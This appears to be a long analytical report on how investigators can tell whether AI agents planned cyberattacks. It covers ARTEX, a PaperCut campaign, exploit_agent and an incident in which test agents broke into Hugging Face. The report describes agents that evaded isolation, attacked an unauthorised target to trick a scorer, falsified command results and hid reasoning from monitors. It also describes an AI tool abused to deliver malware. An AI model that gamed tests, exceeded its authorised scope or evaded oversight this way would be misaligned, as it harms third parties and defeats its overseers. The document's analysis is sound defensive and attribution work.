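ARTEX has no model of its own and uses whichever one the operator supplies. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, the operator chooses which systems to attack, and the model breaks the job into objectives that the software can check. "Planner" and "worker" agents then devise and carry out the attack. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* adds that ARTEX stores two linked maps, one of the victim's systems and the other of every goal, step and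 weakness so far. The planner reads the second map and gives a task to a worker. The worker's results update both maps and trigger the planner again. This cycle repeats until the agents reach the objective.

By design, a person supplies the aim and the target, while a model chooses the order of stages and decides when to change course. Stopping depends largely on how the operator worded the goal. Investigators can check this because the code is public, unlike GTG-1002's scaffold. They would need the right version, since the security company Infrawatch counted more than 130 variants, any of which could contain extra rules. An operator can also write a full plan into the goal, which leaves the planner little to decide.

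@IT's *「人間とは明らかに違う」、15分でシステム深部に入り込むARTEX* summarises details of ARTEX intrusions that Google and the FBI have both published. In one victim's cloud account, ARTEX checked its permissions with 27 operations in 23 seconds. In another, it wrote a test file and deleted it within 0.4 seconds. A short script could have done the same, because listing permissions doesn't require choosing between them.

A different intrusion left better evidence. ARTEX had reached a business system with a valid login and was trying to get from the database to the machine it ran on. The attempt left 240 log events. Some were errors which suggested that several agents with the same goal were overwriting one another's work, though badly synchronised scripts can also collide. After errors, ARTEX rebuilt its scripts and changed how it ran them. The victim had records of both the errors and the changes, so an analyst could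 check whether each change fitted the error before it.

In one case the attacker used a company's own notification system to send a test email to more than 1,300 employees. A careful human intruder would be unlikely to do this, so perhaps nobody approved that step. If a model chose it, the model acted independently and judged the risk of detection poorly. Tests on AISI's ranges could not have revealed that poor judgement because the ranges were undefended.

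The most striking number in a log can be the least useful for telling whether AI planned an attack. Help Net Security reports that a China-aligned group using ARTEX made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in to Microsoft accounts, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. Password-guessing programs have worked this way for decades. The group went from choosing its target to privileged access in under three hours. To learn whether a model planned any of that, investigators would have to look at what happened after a guess worked.

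Victims' logs also leave out what an attacker does before reaching their systems. Microsoft describes an agent that searched public code for leaked passwords and was taking data from a victim's cloud storage five minutes later. The search took place on GitHub, so the victim's systems had no record of how the agent chose its target.

Attackers also don't always use a planning agent to plan. *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* (Kumari) describes an attacker who used a customised version of PentAGI, another open-source framework, for reconnaissance and for scanning organisations in Asia. Those are tactical jobs, even if the software could have done more.

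Attackers can mislead anyone who relies on labels in the logs. In a North Korean campaign that Help Net Security describes, the attackers altered a settings file so that malicious software would download automatically when a developer opened Claude Code. The victim's log would show the download starting with an AI tool, although someone had arranged it beforehand. The same attackers named their access keys after Microsoft's Copilot to blend in.

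ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that ARTEX lets people "with minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against several targets at once. That would be capability uplift as well as throughput uplift. It is plausible, but Microsoft's list of ARTEX users is poor evidence for it. One of them, Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by December 2024, long before ARTEX existed, so the tool probably adds mostly speed for such a group. Evidence of capability uplift would have to come from attackers whose earlier failures are on record.

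### The PaperCut attacker's server

An attacker's server can contain the instructions and the target list, which victims' logs lack. The fullest recent example comes from a campaign against PaperCut, which organisations use to manage printing. Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026) reports the findings of the security company GreyNoise. The attacker, who probably spoke Russian, built a practice network, developed exploits there for two PaperCut flaws, and used AI agents to attack organisations in 48 countries. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, so OpenAI's logs may contain little of what the model wrote.

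Another security company, Hunt.io, found three open folders on the attacker's server. Its report, *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit*, lists the agents' standing instructions, exploit code, research notes, status files and data from victims. The instructions matter most for judging who planned the attack, because any decision they contain was made before the agents started.

Counts from such a server can be a poor measure of an attacker's success. The logs contain 2,165 attempts and five confirmed interactive sessions, but the ratio of 0.2% means very little as a success rate, because the attacker evidently could compromise a system without opening an interactive session. GreyNoise and a third company, Blackpoint Cyber, identified at least 440 compromised copies of PaperCut.

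The evidence on the five planning decisions is mixed. Clubic's *Assisté par des centaines d'agents IA* reports that the attacker continued to set the objectives and limits, and to decide what to do with each network once the agents were in. It also reports that in several organisations nothing more happened for days because he had not intervened. This is good evidence that the agents depended on him for at least some of the next steps, since agents that could decide for themselves would presumably have carried on unless the money for the model had run out.

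It is less clear how the targets were chosen. Education accounted for 204 of the 395 victims, which GreyNoise attributes to the kind of customers PaperCut has, though it can look deliberate. The attacker had listed 28 countries to avoid, but there were victims in several of them, including Russia and China, which GreyNoise describes as "agents gone wild".

That may be right, but a breach of the attacker's instructions isn't necessarily a decision by an agent. At least three things could have happened:

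- An agent read the list, knew where the victim was and attacked anyway.
- The agents that did the break-ins never received the list.
- An agent checked the country and got the wrong answer, for example because the victim's internet address was registered elsewhere.

Only in the first case would the agent have chosen a target against the attacker's wishes. A transcript from one of those break-ins could settle the matter quickly, since it would show whether there was a list and any check the agent made.

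Speed also means different things at different stages of this campaign. Once the exploit and the target list were ready, the agents compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, but working down a list with a finished exploit is automation. Taking over a whole network afterward is harder to script because networks differ, and the takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. The attacker got full control of only 12 of the 395 organisations, about 3%. Those 12 runs, and any in which the agents tried and failed to get full control, would be the best place to look for planning by the agents.

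Files copied from an open server show only what was there at the time. Help Net Security reports that Google found a framework called "Recon" on an open server that also held agent instructions and memory files. Shortly after Google detected it, the open folder became a working dashboard for more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys. An investigator who had copied the files only before this change could have mistaken an operation for a project still in development.

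### exploit_agent

The most prominent claim of an attack without people also relies on evidence from an open server. On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group published its report on exploit_agent, the framework that turns security updates into exploits and runs them without human approval. The report supports three claims to very different degrees.

Google had the server the software ran on, so it is fairly clear what the software was built to do. It attacks "n-day" flaws, which the maker has already fixed but many users have not yet patched. These are easier for a model than unknown flaws. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* explains that the model only has to read the versions from before and after the fix, along with the maker's notes, instead of searching the whole program.

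It is less clear what the framework actually did. Help Net Security reports that a comment in Russian in the framework's configuration file describes its access keys for models as "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)". "Pilot" suggests a trial, although people often leave such labels in place long after a trial ends. Google's Kelli Vanderlee, one of the report's four authors, goes further in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling it the first example Google has identified of an attacker automating the whole sequence "to gain unauthorised access to organisations". Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told the same outlet more cautiously that the system was "set up" to go from a published fix to an attempted break-in.

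The difference between an attempt and a break-in matters because exploits written by models often fail. After the makers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits that did not work appeared online. A framework that launches every draft exploit automatically could make many attempts without breaking in anywhere. Google has not disclosed how many organisations the attacker breached, though it must know more about this than it has made public.

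The claim that exploit_agent caused the theft is the weakest of the three. The server held data stolen from victims, but it also held scripts for guessing passwords and for planting webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a website. The data could have come from a break-in that began with a guessed password. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google does not explicitly connect the stolen data to any exploit that the framework generated. Another script removed webshells left by other attackers, so the operator apparently expected some victims to have had earlier intruders, which makes it even harder to tell how anyone got in.

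Three timestamps for one victim would largely settle whether exploit_agent obtained the stolen files with its exploit. If it finished the exploit at 14:02, the same exploit reached the victim's website at 14:03 and the first stolen file left at 14:10, there would be little doubt that it did. The attacker's server should hold the first time and the victim's logs the other two. If the stolen files had left a week before the update came out, exploit_agent could not have obtained them that way.

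If all three claims are true, the framework broke into organisations and took their data without a human operator. A person might still have planned everything, because the framework appears to follow a fixed sequence. Its timing also depends on other people, because each cycle starts when a software maker publishes an update. A pipeline like this can run for months without any new planning by its builder. The code would show whether any model can leave the sequence, for instance by giving up on one application because another looks more promising.

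Press coverage mostly ignores these distinctions. Kumari's headline calls the finding the "first autonomous AI cyberattack", and Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* encourages that reading. Yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the next three to six months. Google's title and its forecast are consistent only if "autonomous" means running unattended in the title and something more demanding in the forecast.

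### Transcripts

Investigators could answer most of the questions above from a transcript, but they rarely get one from a real attack, though they sometimes get parts of one. An agent usually includes a record of what it has done so far in each request to a model, so whoever receives the request also receives part of the transcript.

*Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* reports that between 3 October and 5 November 2026, Amazon's decoy systems, which imitated popular model services, received requests from ARTEX agents that contained the agents' own campaign records. In the most significant campaign, the attackers stole access to AI models and used it to search for more passwords and keys. Amazon concluded that the agents were running sustained operations with minimal human involvement.

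This evidence is unusually direct because it shows what the agents had recorded about their own work as well as what they did to one victim. However, a decoy records an attack only up to the moment of the request, and it will not capture a realistic next decision unless it answers as a real model would. The sample is also unusual because it contains only agents that sent their requests to a fake service, which a more careful operator might have noticed.

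ARTEX's map of goals and steps could be even more useful, because it is close to the list of decision points that nobody has published for GTG-1002. The map is stored in an ordinary database on the operator's machine. According to @IT, the FBI counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November. If investigators lawfully obtained the database from even a few of them, they could see which steps followed from findings and compare attacks.

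Even a complete transcript begins only when the agent starts running, so it contains the goal but not any earlier argument between people about what the goal should be. It may not show whether a person or another model wrote the instructions. An agent's stated reasons can also be false, as with JADEPUFFER's note about a backup that Sysdig could not find.

### Which attacks become public

Every case in this section is public because a company chose to publish it, and most of those companies sell protection against the kinds of attack they describe. Google's short post on exploit_agent describes the finding and, in the next paragraph, Google's own product, Google AI Threat Defense. NDTV notes this commercial interest and adds, fairly, that it does not invalidate the research.

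Google's record also offers some evidence that it is not simply exaggerating. In March 2026, its Mandiant unit declined to describe 2025 as the year AI began to cause breaches directly, according to Hindustan Times. A company that only wanted to frighten customers would be unlikely to write that. Google's commercial interest probably affects its use of words such as "autonomous" and "era" more than its claim that the server existed.

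Unpublished evidence is a bigger obstacle to checking claims about planning. Companies have good reasons to withhold some details, but they can still publish a lot. Hunt.io gave its victim data to the national computer-security teams of the affected countries, then published the attacker's methods and traces. Google could publish how many exploits exploit_agent launched, how many worked and what it did after a failure, without naming anyone.

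Defenders are also more likely to detect noisy attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wrote in November that agent frameworks "trade stealth for speed", generating heavy traffic and touching almost everything they find. Records from open servers are similarly skewed, because they come from attackers who were careless about their own security.

Differences in detection rates can greatly distort agents' share of known cases. Suppose that agents run 100 of 1,000 intrusions and people run the other 900. If victims detect 80% of the agents' intrusions and 40% of the people's, they find 80 and 360, so agents account for 18% of known cases when their true share is 10%. If agents then become harder to detect and victims find only 20% of their intrusions, agents account for 20 of 380 known cases, or 5%. Anyone who followed the published cases would think that attackers were using agents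 less, although agents still ran 100 of the 1,000 intrusions.

Once investigators have found an intrusion, they must also recognise whether an agent carried it out. At present they rely largely on the same noisy behaviour, such as speed and repetition, so they might mistake an agent that worked slowly and repeated nothing for a person. According to @IT, Google expects the signs that distinguish AI-run attacks to become rarer as agents and their operators improve.

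Neither problem can be fully solved, because nobody can study intrusions that no one has noticed. Investigators could at least avoid selecting cases because the attack was conspicuous. An incident-response firm could take every intrusion it handled in one quarter, whether or not anyone suspected AI, and ask the main model providers to search their logs for the same attackers. The search would still miss locally run models, but it would find some of the less conspicuous AI agents that are now mistaken for human attackers.

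## Attacks in which no human chose the target

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, although no person had asked them to. Investigators knew that nobody was directing the agents, which they have to infer in most criminal cases. Because there was no human attacker to speed up and OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, the case is a useful comparison for attacks in which the human role is uncertain.

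### The attack on Hugging Face

The two main accounts, both published in August 2026, are OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. METR worked with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited through that flaw, which made the task impossible for many agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

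OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they got around both restrictions. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories.

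The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents that used the board. Of the 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in total, the attackers were 3.5% of them, but that figure is a poor measure of how readily an agent would join, because most agents never found the board.

### The reasons the agents gave

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the benchmark. OpenAI similarly says the agents were trying to solve their tasks. METR gives a more specific and stranger explanation.

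Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. They therefore looked for ways to trick the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face, a real company, to search records of other runs for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this transcript check.

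METR had a model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find task solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or infrastructure for shared use | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
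| To reset the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records were for about 30%, so the early reports were incomplete rather than wrong. The two reasons overlap, since an agent might want a record of another run to copy its solution or to learn how the scorer had judged it.

### What the test supplied and what the agents decided

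The test supplied the final aim, which was to pass. The agents added the intermediate aim of tricking the scorer, against instructions that limited each of them to the specified flaw.

The agents also chose the target. On 9 July, the agent that had started the board came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that looked useful, and asked the others whether anyone had credentials for the site. Another agent found some the next day. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", so at least that agent understood that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face. This is much clearer evidence of a model choosing its own target than the PaperCut campaign, which had victims in forbidden countries but whose agents may never have received the list of exclusions.

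Training may have influenced the choice. OpenAI reports that in May, an agent in a training run used an exposed credential to search Hugging Face for a missing file. If the research model had learned to look there, the idea wasn't original, but it could still have made the decision itself, because the agent had found a relevant dataset.

No person set the order of the stages, and many of the agents did not set it either. One agent with a large budget sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work among the rest. Like the twenty helpers searching parish registers, an agent that took one of these jobs followed a plan it had not made, but its plan came from another agent instead of a person. The group as a whole was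 therefore more autonomous than many of its members.

There is good evidence that the agents decided when to change course. Early on 11 July, one discovered how to read data from Hugging Face's servers. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to over 90%, and one wrote that it was leaving another project because of the discovery. Some may have joined only because others did. Later, a coordinator had agents check whether Hugging Face was connected to the programs in the test. They found no connection, and the coordinator seemed to give up. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of budget.

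The agents sometimes sought approval from each other before acting. One asked the board for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and request access. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and the first agent complied. Elsewhere, an agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. The only approvals here came from other agents, though an investigator who saw only a pause before a risky step might infer that a person was approving it.

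The transcripts contain the least evidence about the decision to stop. Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR suspects that something outside their control ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day. At least one agent had refused to take part because it recognised the attack as malicious, but ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

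### An unremarkable pace

A human team could have carried out the main steps of the attack at the same speed. According to METR's reconstruction, an agent found working credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July. An agent first read data from the servers 19 hours later, and the first command ran on them about 11 hours after that. Hundreds of agents were working in parallel between these steps, but a victim that noticed only the steps would have had no reason to rule out human attackers.

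OpenAI did not recognise the attack as its own at first either. After Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were probably responsible.

### Whether the stated reasons were the real ones

METR's account of the motive relies on the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Here, an agent's stated reason counts as the real one if the agent would have acted differently without it.

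The agents had little apparent incentive to make their reasoning look good. OpenAI tries to avoid training models on their chains of thought, and the agents seemed unconcerned that the scorer might read theirs. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The reasons the agents gave also fit much of what they did, since they spent days on other ways to trick the scorer before they turned to Hugging Face.

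However, the 100 agents in the table had 367 reasons between them, or nearly four each, and listing an agent's reasons doesn't show which one was decisive. METR also found that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them. An agent that joined because everyone else had could still have repeated what it had read on the board about the scorer.

To separate these explanations, researchers could recreate the situation and tell half the agents that the scorer checks only the flag. If far fewer agents attacked in that half than in the other half, the expected check on their transcripts was probably a cause. Researchers could also vary how many other agents appeared to have joined. METR could not run such a test on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

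The classifications may contain errors. METR had far too much text for people to read, so it relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and the investigators did not have time to check the table of reasons closely. The agents had also falsified the recorded result of a command in at least 96 of the about 1,300 transcripts. All the examples METR found were small, obvious tests, but better forgeries would have been harder to find.

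OpenAI also controlled the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential information, although METR says that no redactions affected its conclusions except where noted. The finding that OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their instructions embarrasses the company, so these terms are unlikely to have produced it. The terms matter more for judging the finding about the agents' motive, because wanting to pass a test sounds less alarming than wanting to do harm. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes in a summary of the same title that a search for attempts to deceive people found only a few, such as a misleading description of a malicious code change.

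Better evidence about motives may require more than transcripts. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says researchers need ways to audit models beyond examining their chains of thought. But investigators can establish who planned the Hugging Face attack without settling the motive, because no person chose Hugging Face as the target, and that would be true even if every agent's stated reason were false.

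### Unrequested targets in a simulation

AISI used a simulation to test how often models attack targets that nobody gave them, which a single incident can't establish. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims by compromising software they rely on. Outside testers also saw Astra create fake identities, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

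This simulation measures whether a model will launch an attack that nobody requested, whereas AISI's ranges measure whether it can complete one that someone has requested. A model could succeed in every run on a range without ever attacking anything out of scope, or it could often go out of scope and fail.

The two figures still partly reflect ability, because they count completed attacks. If both models attempted an attack in 35% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 83% of its attempts and Sol in 18%, the figures would be about 29% and 6%, even though both had gone out of scope equally often. To separate willingness from ability, researchers would need to count attempts as well as completions.

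Chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 completed attacks for Astra and 3 for Sol. With those counts, the difference would be 23 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 8 to 37.

The cyber classifiers, which might have stopped many of the attacks, were also off in this simulation, so the 29.2% does not estimate how often Astra would do this in ordinary use. Turning them off shows the model's own behavior more clearly and is closer to the situation of an attacker who has got around the safeguards.

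OpenAI's own test, designed in response to the Hugging Face incident, ranked the models the other way round. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI reports that Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases when given a difficult or impossible task, while Astra never did. Astra may have become better at respecting limits in that kind of situation but not in the one AISI simulated. It may also have recognised one of the tests as a test. In Astra's system card, the document that reports its safety testing, OpenAI lists such awareness as a limitation of its results. Either way, how often a model chooses its own targets in one scenario is a poor guide to how often it will do so in another.

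The wording of the instructions also matters. Sol took its two unauthorised actions during AISI's July comparison of seven models, which covered 122 runs on two cyber ranges. OpenAI points out that the prompt did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. An agent that exceeds unclear limits may have misunderstood them, but the agent that wrote that only the target server was authorised had understood its limits.

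### Criminal and state operations

The Hugging Face attack was more realistic than AISI's ranges in that the agents broke into a working company whose staff eventually shut them out, but it was unusual in other ways. Few attackers could run tens of thousands of agents for days, and nobody outside OpenAI had the model that carried out most of the attack. Sol, which was publicly available, played a smaller part. OpenAI reports that one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, but the agent was reproducing a method that had already worked. The public version of Sol also has safeguards that OpenAI had disabled for the test.

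Criminals and spies also have reasons to keep choosing the main target themselves. A spy who wants a particular ministry's files gains nothing if the agents break into a university instead. An extortionist may care much less who the victim is and could let an agent pick any company that seems able to pay. Agents' ability to choose a target is therefore weak evidence that they did so in a particular criminal attack.

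Attackers could still create some of the same pressure unintentionally. METR thinks impossible tasks drove the agents to search widely for ways to cheat. A criminal who tells an agent to break into a very well-defended bank may also be giving it a task it cannot complete directly, and the agent may look for a way in through another company.

The case probably applies best to real operations that involve secondary targets of this kind. The agents attacked Hugging Face as a means to something else, and exploited at least one other service along the way. Similarly, if a criminal told an agent to attack a bank, the agent might first break into a supplier that the criminal had never heard of. Investigators who had only the supplier's logs could spend a long time looking for a person's reason for attacking it.

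## Weighing the indicators together

An investigator with only a supplier's logs might find a high request rate, a few fast recoveries and some code that looks AI-written. None of these settles who planned the attack. Weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent of each other. Likelihood ratios are the standard way to combine them.

### Combining evidence with likelihood ratios

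A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. Here the first explanation is that the model set and revised the plan, and the second is that a human set it, either by giving orders or by writing it into the scaffold. If a trace appears in 60% of attacks that models plan and 30% of attacks that people plan, its ratio is 60 ÷ 30 = 2 in favour of the model. A ratio of 1 favours neither explanation, and a ratio below 1 favours the human.

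The investigator starts with the prior odds, the odds before looking at any traces, and multiplies them by each ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 (0.25) mean a probability of 0.25 ÷ 1.25 = 20%. The numbers in this illustration are invented.

| Evidence | Ratio | Odds for the model | Probability that the model planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.25 | 20% |
| High request rate | 1.2 | 0.3 | 23% |
| Fast recovery from errors | 2 | 0.6 | 37.5% |
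| Transcript showing an uninstructed change of plan | 10 | 6 | 86% |

The request rate hardly matters because human-planned attacks produce it almost as often as AI-planned ones. The transcript matters far more than the other two traces combined, but it still leaves a 14% chance that a human set the plan. For example, the switch might have come from a retry rule or from a hint that investigators never found.

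Nobody has published measured ratios for these traces. Researchers could estimate them by running many attacks in a cyber range, half with a written plan and half with only a goal, and counting how often each trace appears in each half. Until someone does, investigators should try a range of values and check whether their conclusion holds. Lowering the transcript's ratio to 3 reduces the final probability from 86% to 64%. Keeping the original ratios but lowering the prior odds to 1 to 20 reduces it to 55%.

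The ratio may be lower for transcripts of the newest models. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. OpenAI bases this largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so the problem may be smaller in ordinary use. Even so, a ratio of 10 should be based much more on what the agent found and did than on the reasons it gave.

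The prior should depend on the model and scaffold. It should be higher for a model that can get through Zero Energy alone than for one that gets lost after the first machine. Evidence can also point towards human planning. If investigators in the illustration had found a playbook of the attack's stages instead of the transcript, and the playbook's likelihood ratio was 0.1, the probability of independent planning by the AI would have dropped from 37.5% to about 6%.

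The two explanations also leave out mixed cases, in which a person sets the aim and the model decides the order of stages. The best way to handle them is with a separate calculation for each of the five planning decisions.

### Counting the same evidence twice

An investigator can multiply the likelihood ratios for different traces only if the traces are independent once it is known who planned the attack. A high request rate and fast recovery probably aren't independent in this sense, because one automated loop can cause both, whether or not the model planned the attack.

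Suppose researchers study 80 attacks that models planned and 80 that people planned. The loop is present in 60 of the model-planned attacks and 30 of the human-planned ones, and it always produces both traces. Some attacks without the loop also have a high request rate because they use ordinary scripts.

| Trace | Attacks that models planned | Attacks that people planned | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
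| High request rate | 72 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 1.2 |
| Fast recovery | 60 of 80 | 30 of 80 | 2 |
| Both together | 60 of 80 | 30 of 80 | 2 |

The separate ratios are the same as in the illustration, but the ratio for both traces together is 2, not 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, because the request rate adds no further evidence once the investigator has seen the fast recovery. The correct probability is therefore 33% instead of 37.5% before the transcript, and 83% instead of 86% after it.

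That error is small, but it grows quickly with the number of traces. If an investigator listed five effects of the same loop, each with a ratio of 2, and multiplied the ratios, the probability would rise from 20% to 89% instead of to 33%.

A transcript can also record the same event as another trace. If the change of plan in the transcript is the same event as the fast recovery in the victim's log, the investigator should drop the ratio for the recovery, which leaves odds of 0.25 × 1.2 × 10 = 3, or a probability of 75%. Similarly, ten news articles based on one company's account count as one piece of evidence.

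### The indicators side by side

In the table below, an innocent explanation is one in which the model did little or no planning of the attack.

| Indicator | What it supports | Commonest innocent explanation | Record that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People complete more attacks, or finish sooner, with AI | Uplift | The model helped with steps that a person chose | Chat logs from a randomised trial, with results for everyone who took part |
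| An agent completes a cyber range alone | Ability to order stages and change course | The range or scaffold supplied the route | Repeat runs with one finding changed |
| A long time horizon | Ability to do long tasks unaided | The tasks were long but needed little planning | Results on equally long tasks with more dead ends |
| AI does most of the work | Automation | A person made the few decisions that mattered | A list of decision points and who settled each |
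| Few human approvals | Automation | The operator wrote the decisions into a playbook | The playbook, and the operator's refusals and edits |
| A high request rate | Automation | A script, or many agents working in parallel | One agent's requests and results in order |
| The model reads far more than it writes | Nobody read most of the raw data | Agents reread their own history at every step | The prompts, with repeated text removed |
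| Fast recovery from errors | A model wrote the fixes | The scaffold returned every error with an order to fix it | The scaffold's code and the transcript |
| A new approach after a failure | Planning | A retry rule, or a hint from a person | The instructions, the scaffold's code and all human messages |
| Difficult or AI-styled code | A skilled author or help from AI | A person used AI to write a tool and then ran the attack | The development files and a record of who ran the tool |
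| Common or rare tools | Very little | Attackers use whatever is free and works | What prompted each use |
| Many techniques | Broad activity | A person asked for help with many separate jobs | A timed log of who chose each step |
| A victim outside the agent's instructions | The model's own choice of target | The agent never received the limits, or misread them | The transcript from that break-in |
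| The agent's stated reasons | Diagnosis or planning | The agent repeated its instructions or other agents | Reruns with the supposed reason removed |

Most of the traces that make headlines support automation. The few that support planning are in records that victims rarely have.

### Findings at three levels

Investigators had to weigh incomplete evidence about responsibility long before attackers used AI. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution, the work of establishing who is behind an attack, means reducing uncertainty at three levels and is not a problem that investigators either solve or don't. The technical level covers how the attack worked, the operational level covers how its parts fitted together and what kind of attacker could have run it, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why.

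The same division works well for attacks that involve AI. At the technical level, investigators can ask whether a model wrote and ran the commands. At the operational level, they can ask who or what put the stages in order, and at the strategic level, who or what chose the aim and victim. Each finding should have its own level of confidence.

The evidence on JADEPUFFER, for instance, supports high confidence that a language model wrote the code during the attack, but only low confidence that the agent chose the order of stages, because Sysdig never saw its instructions. Confidence that a person chose the victim can also be high, because Sysdig says so. The sentence "AI ran the attack" does not separate these three findings, and readers will probably assume the high confidence in the first applies to the others.

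Words such as "high" and "medium" are also vague. One analyst might use "high confidence" for 80% and another for 95%, so a report is more useful if it also gives a range of probabilities. The range can be wide. In the illustration, before the transcript is considered, "between 20% and 50%" is a reasonable estimate of the probability that the AI planned independently, and it shows that human planning is still at least as likely.

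### How much proof a decision needs

Rid and Buchanan also argued that attribution depends on what is at stake. The same 37.5% can be enough for one decision and far too little for another, because the harm from each of the two possible mistakes depends on the decision.

Suppose a hospital's security team is deciding whether to prepare for an attack that changes course overnight while its operator sleeps. If preparing needlessly does 1 unit of harm and being unprepared does 9, the team should prepare when the probability is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 10%, so 37.5% is high enough. A company deciding whether to announce the first attack planned by AI may need a much higher probability. If a false announcement would do 19 times as much harm as staying silent about a real case, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 95%. Even with the transcript in the illustration, the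 probability is below that threshold.

Some decisions don't depend on whether a human or the AI planned the attack. For example, Anthropic could ban the GTG-1002 accounts as soon as it knew the operators were breaking into companies.

AI companies can reasonably act on weak evidence when deciding how to protect a new model, because too little protection may lead to a disaster, while too much only adds unnecessary safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties, confirms that OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* notes that Google, in its safety summary for that model, also could not rule out various thresholds. Such a decision is a precaution, so citing it as a finding that the model can plan attacks would be a mistake.

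### OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds

Both companies define levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out its High and Critical levels. OpenAI was already rewriting the document when it assessed Astra in September, but it still used the document's definition of Critical.

| Level | What the model can do | What the level turns on |
|---|---|---|
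| OpenAI, High | It "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Scale, mainly through automation |
| OpenAI, Critical (exploit route) | It develops "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" | Independent technical work |
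| OpenAI, Critical (strategy route) | It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies" for attacking hardened targets from only a high-level goal | Independent planning towards an aim that a person supplies |
| Google, cyber uplift | It gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assistance, whoever does the planning |

A model can qualify as Critical by either route, but only the strategy route requires strategic planning. A model could satisfy the exploit route by finding and exploiting flaws in systems that people chose for it. This is very difficult, but it can still be tactical execution.

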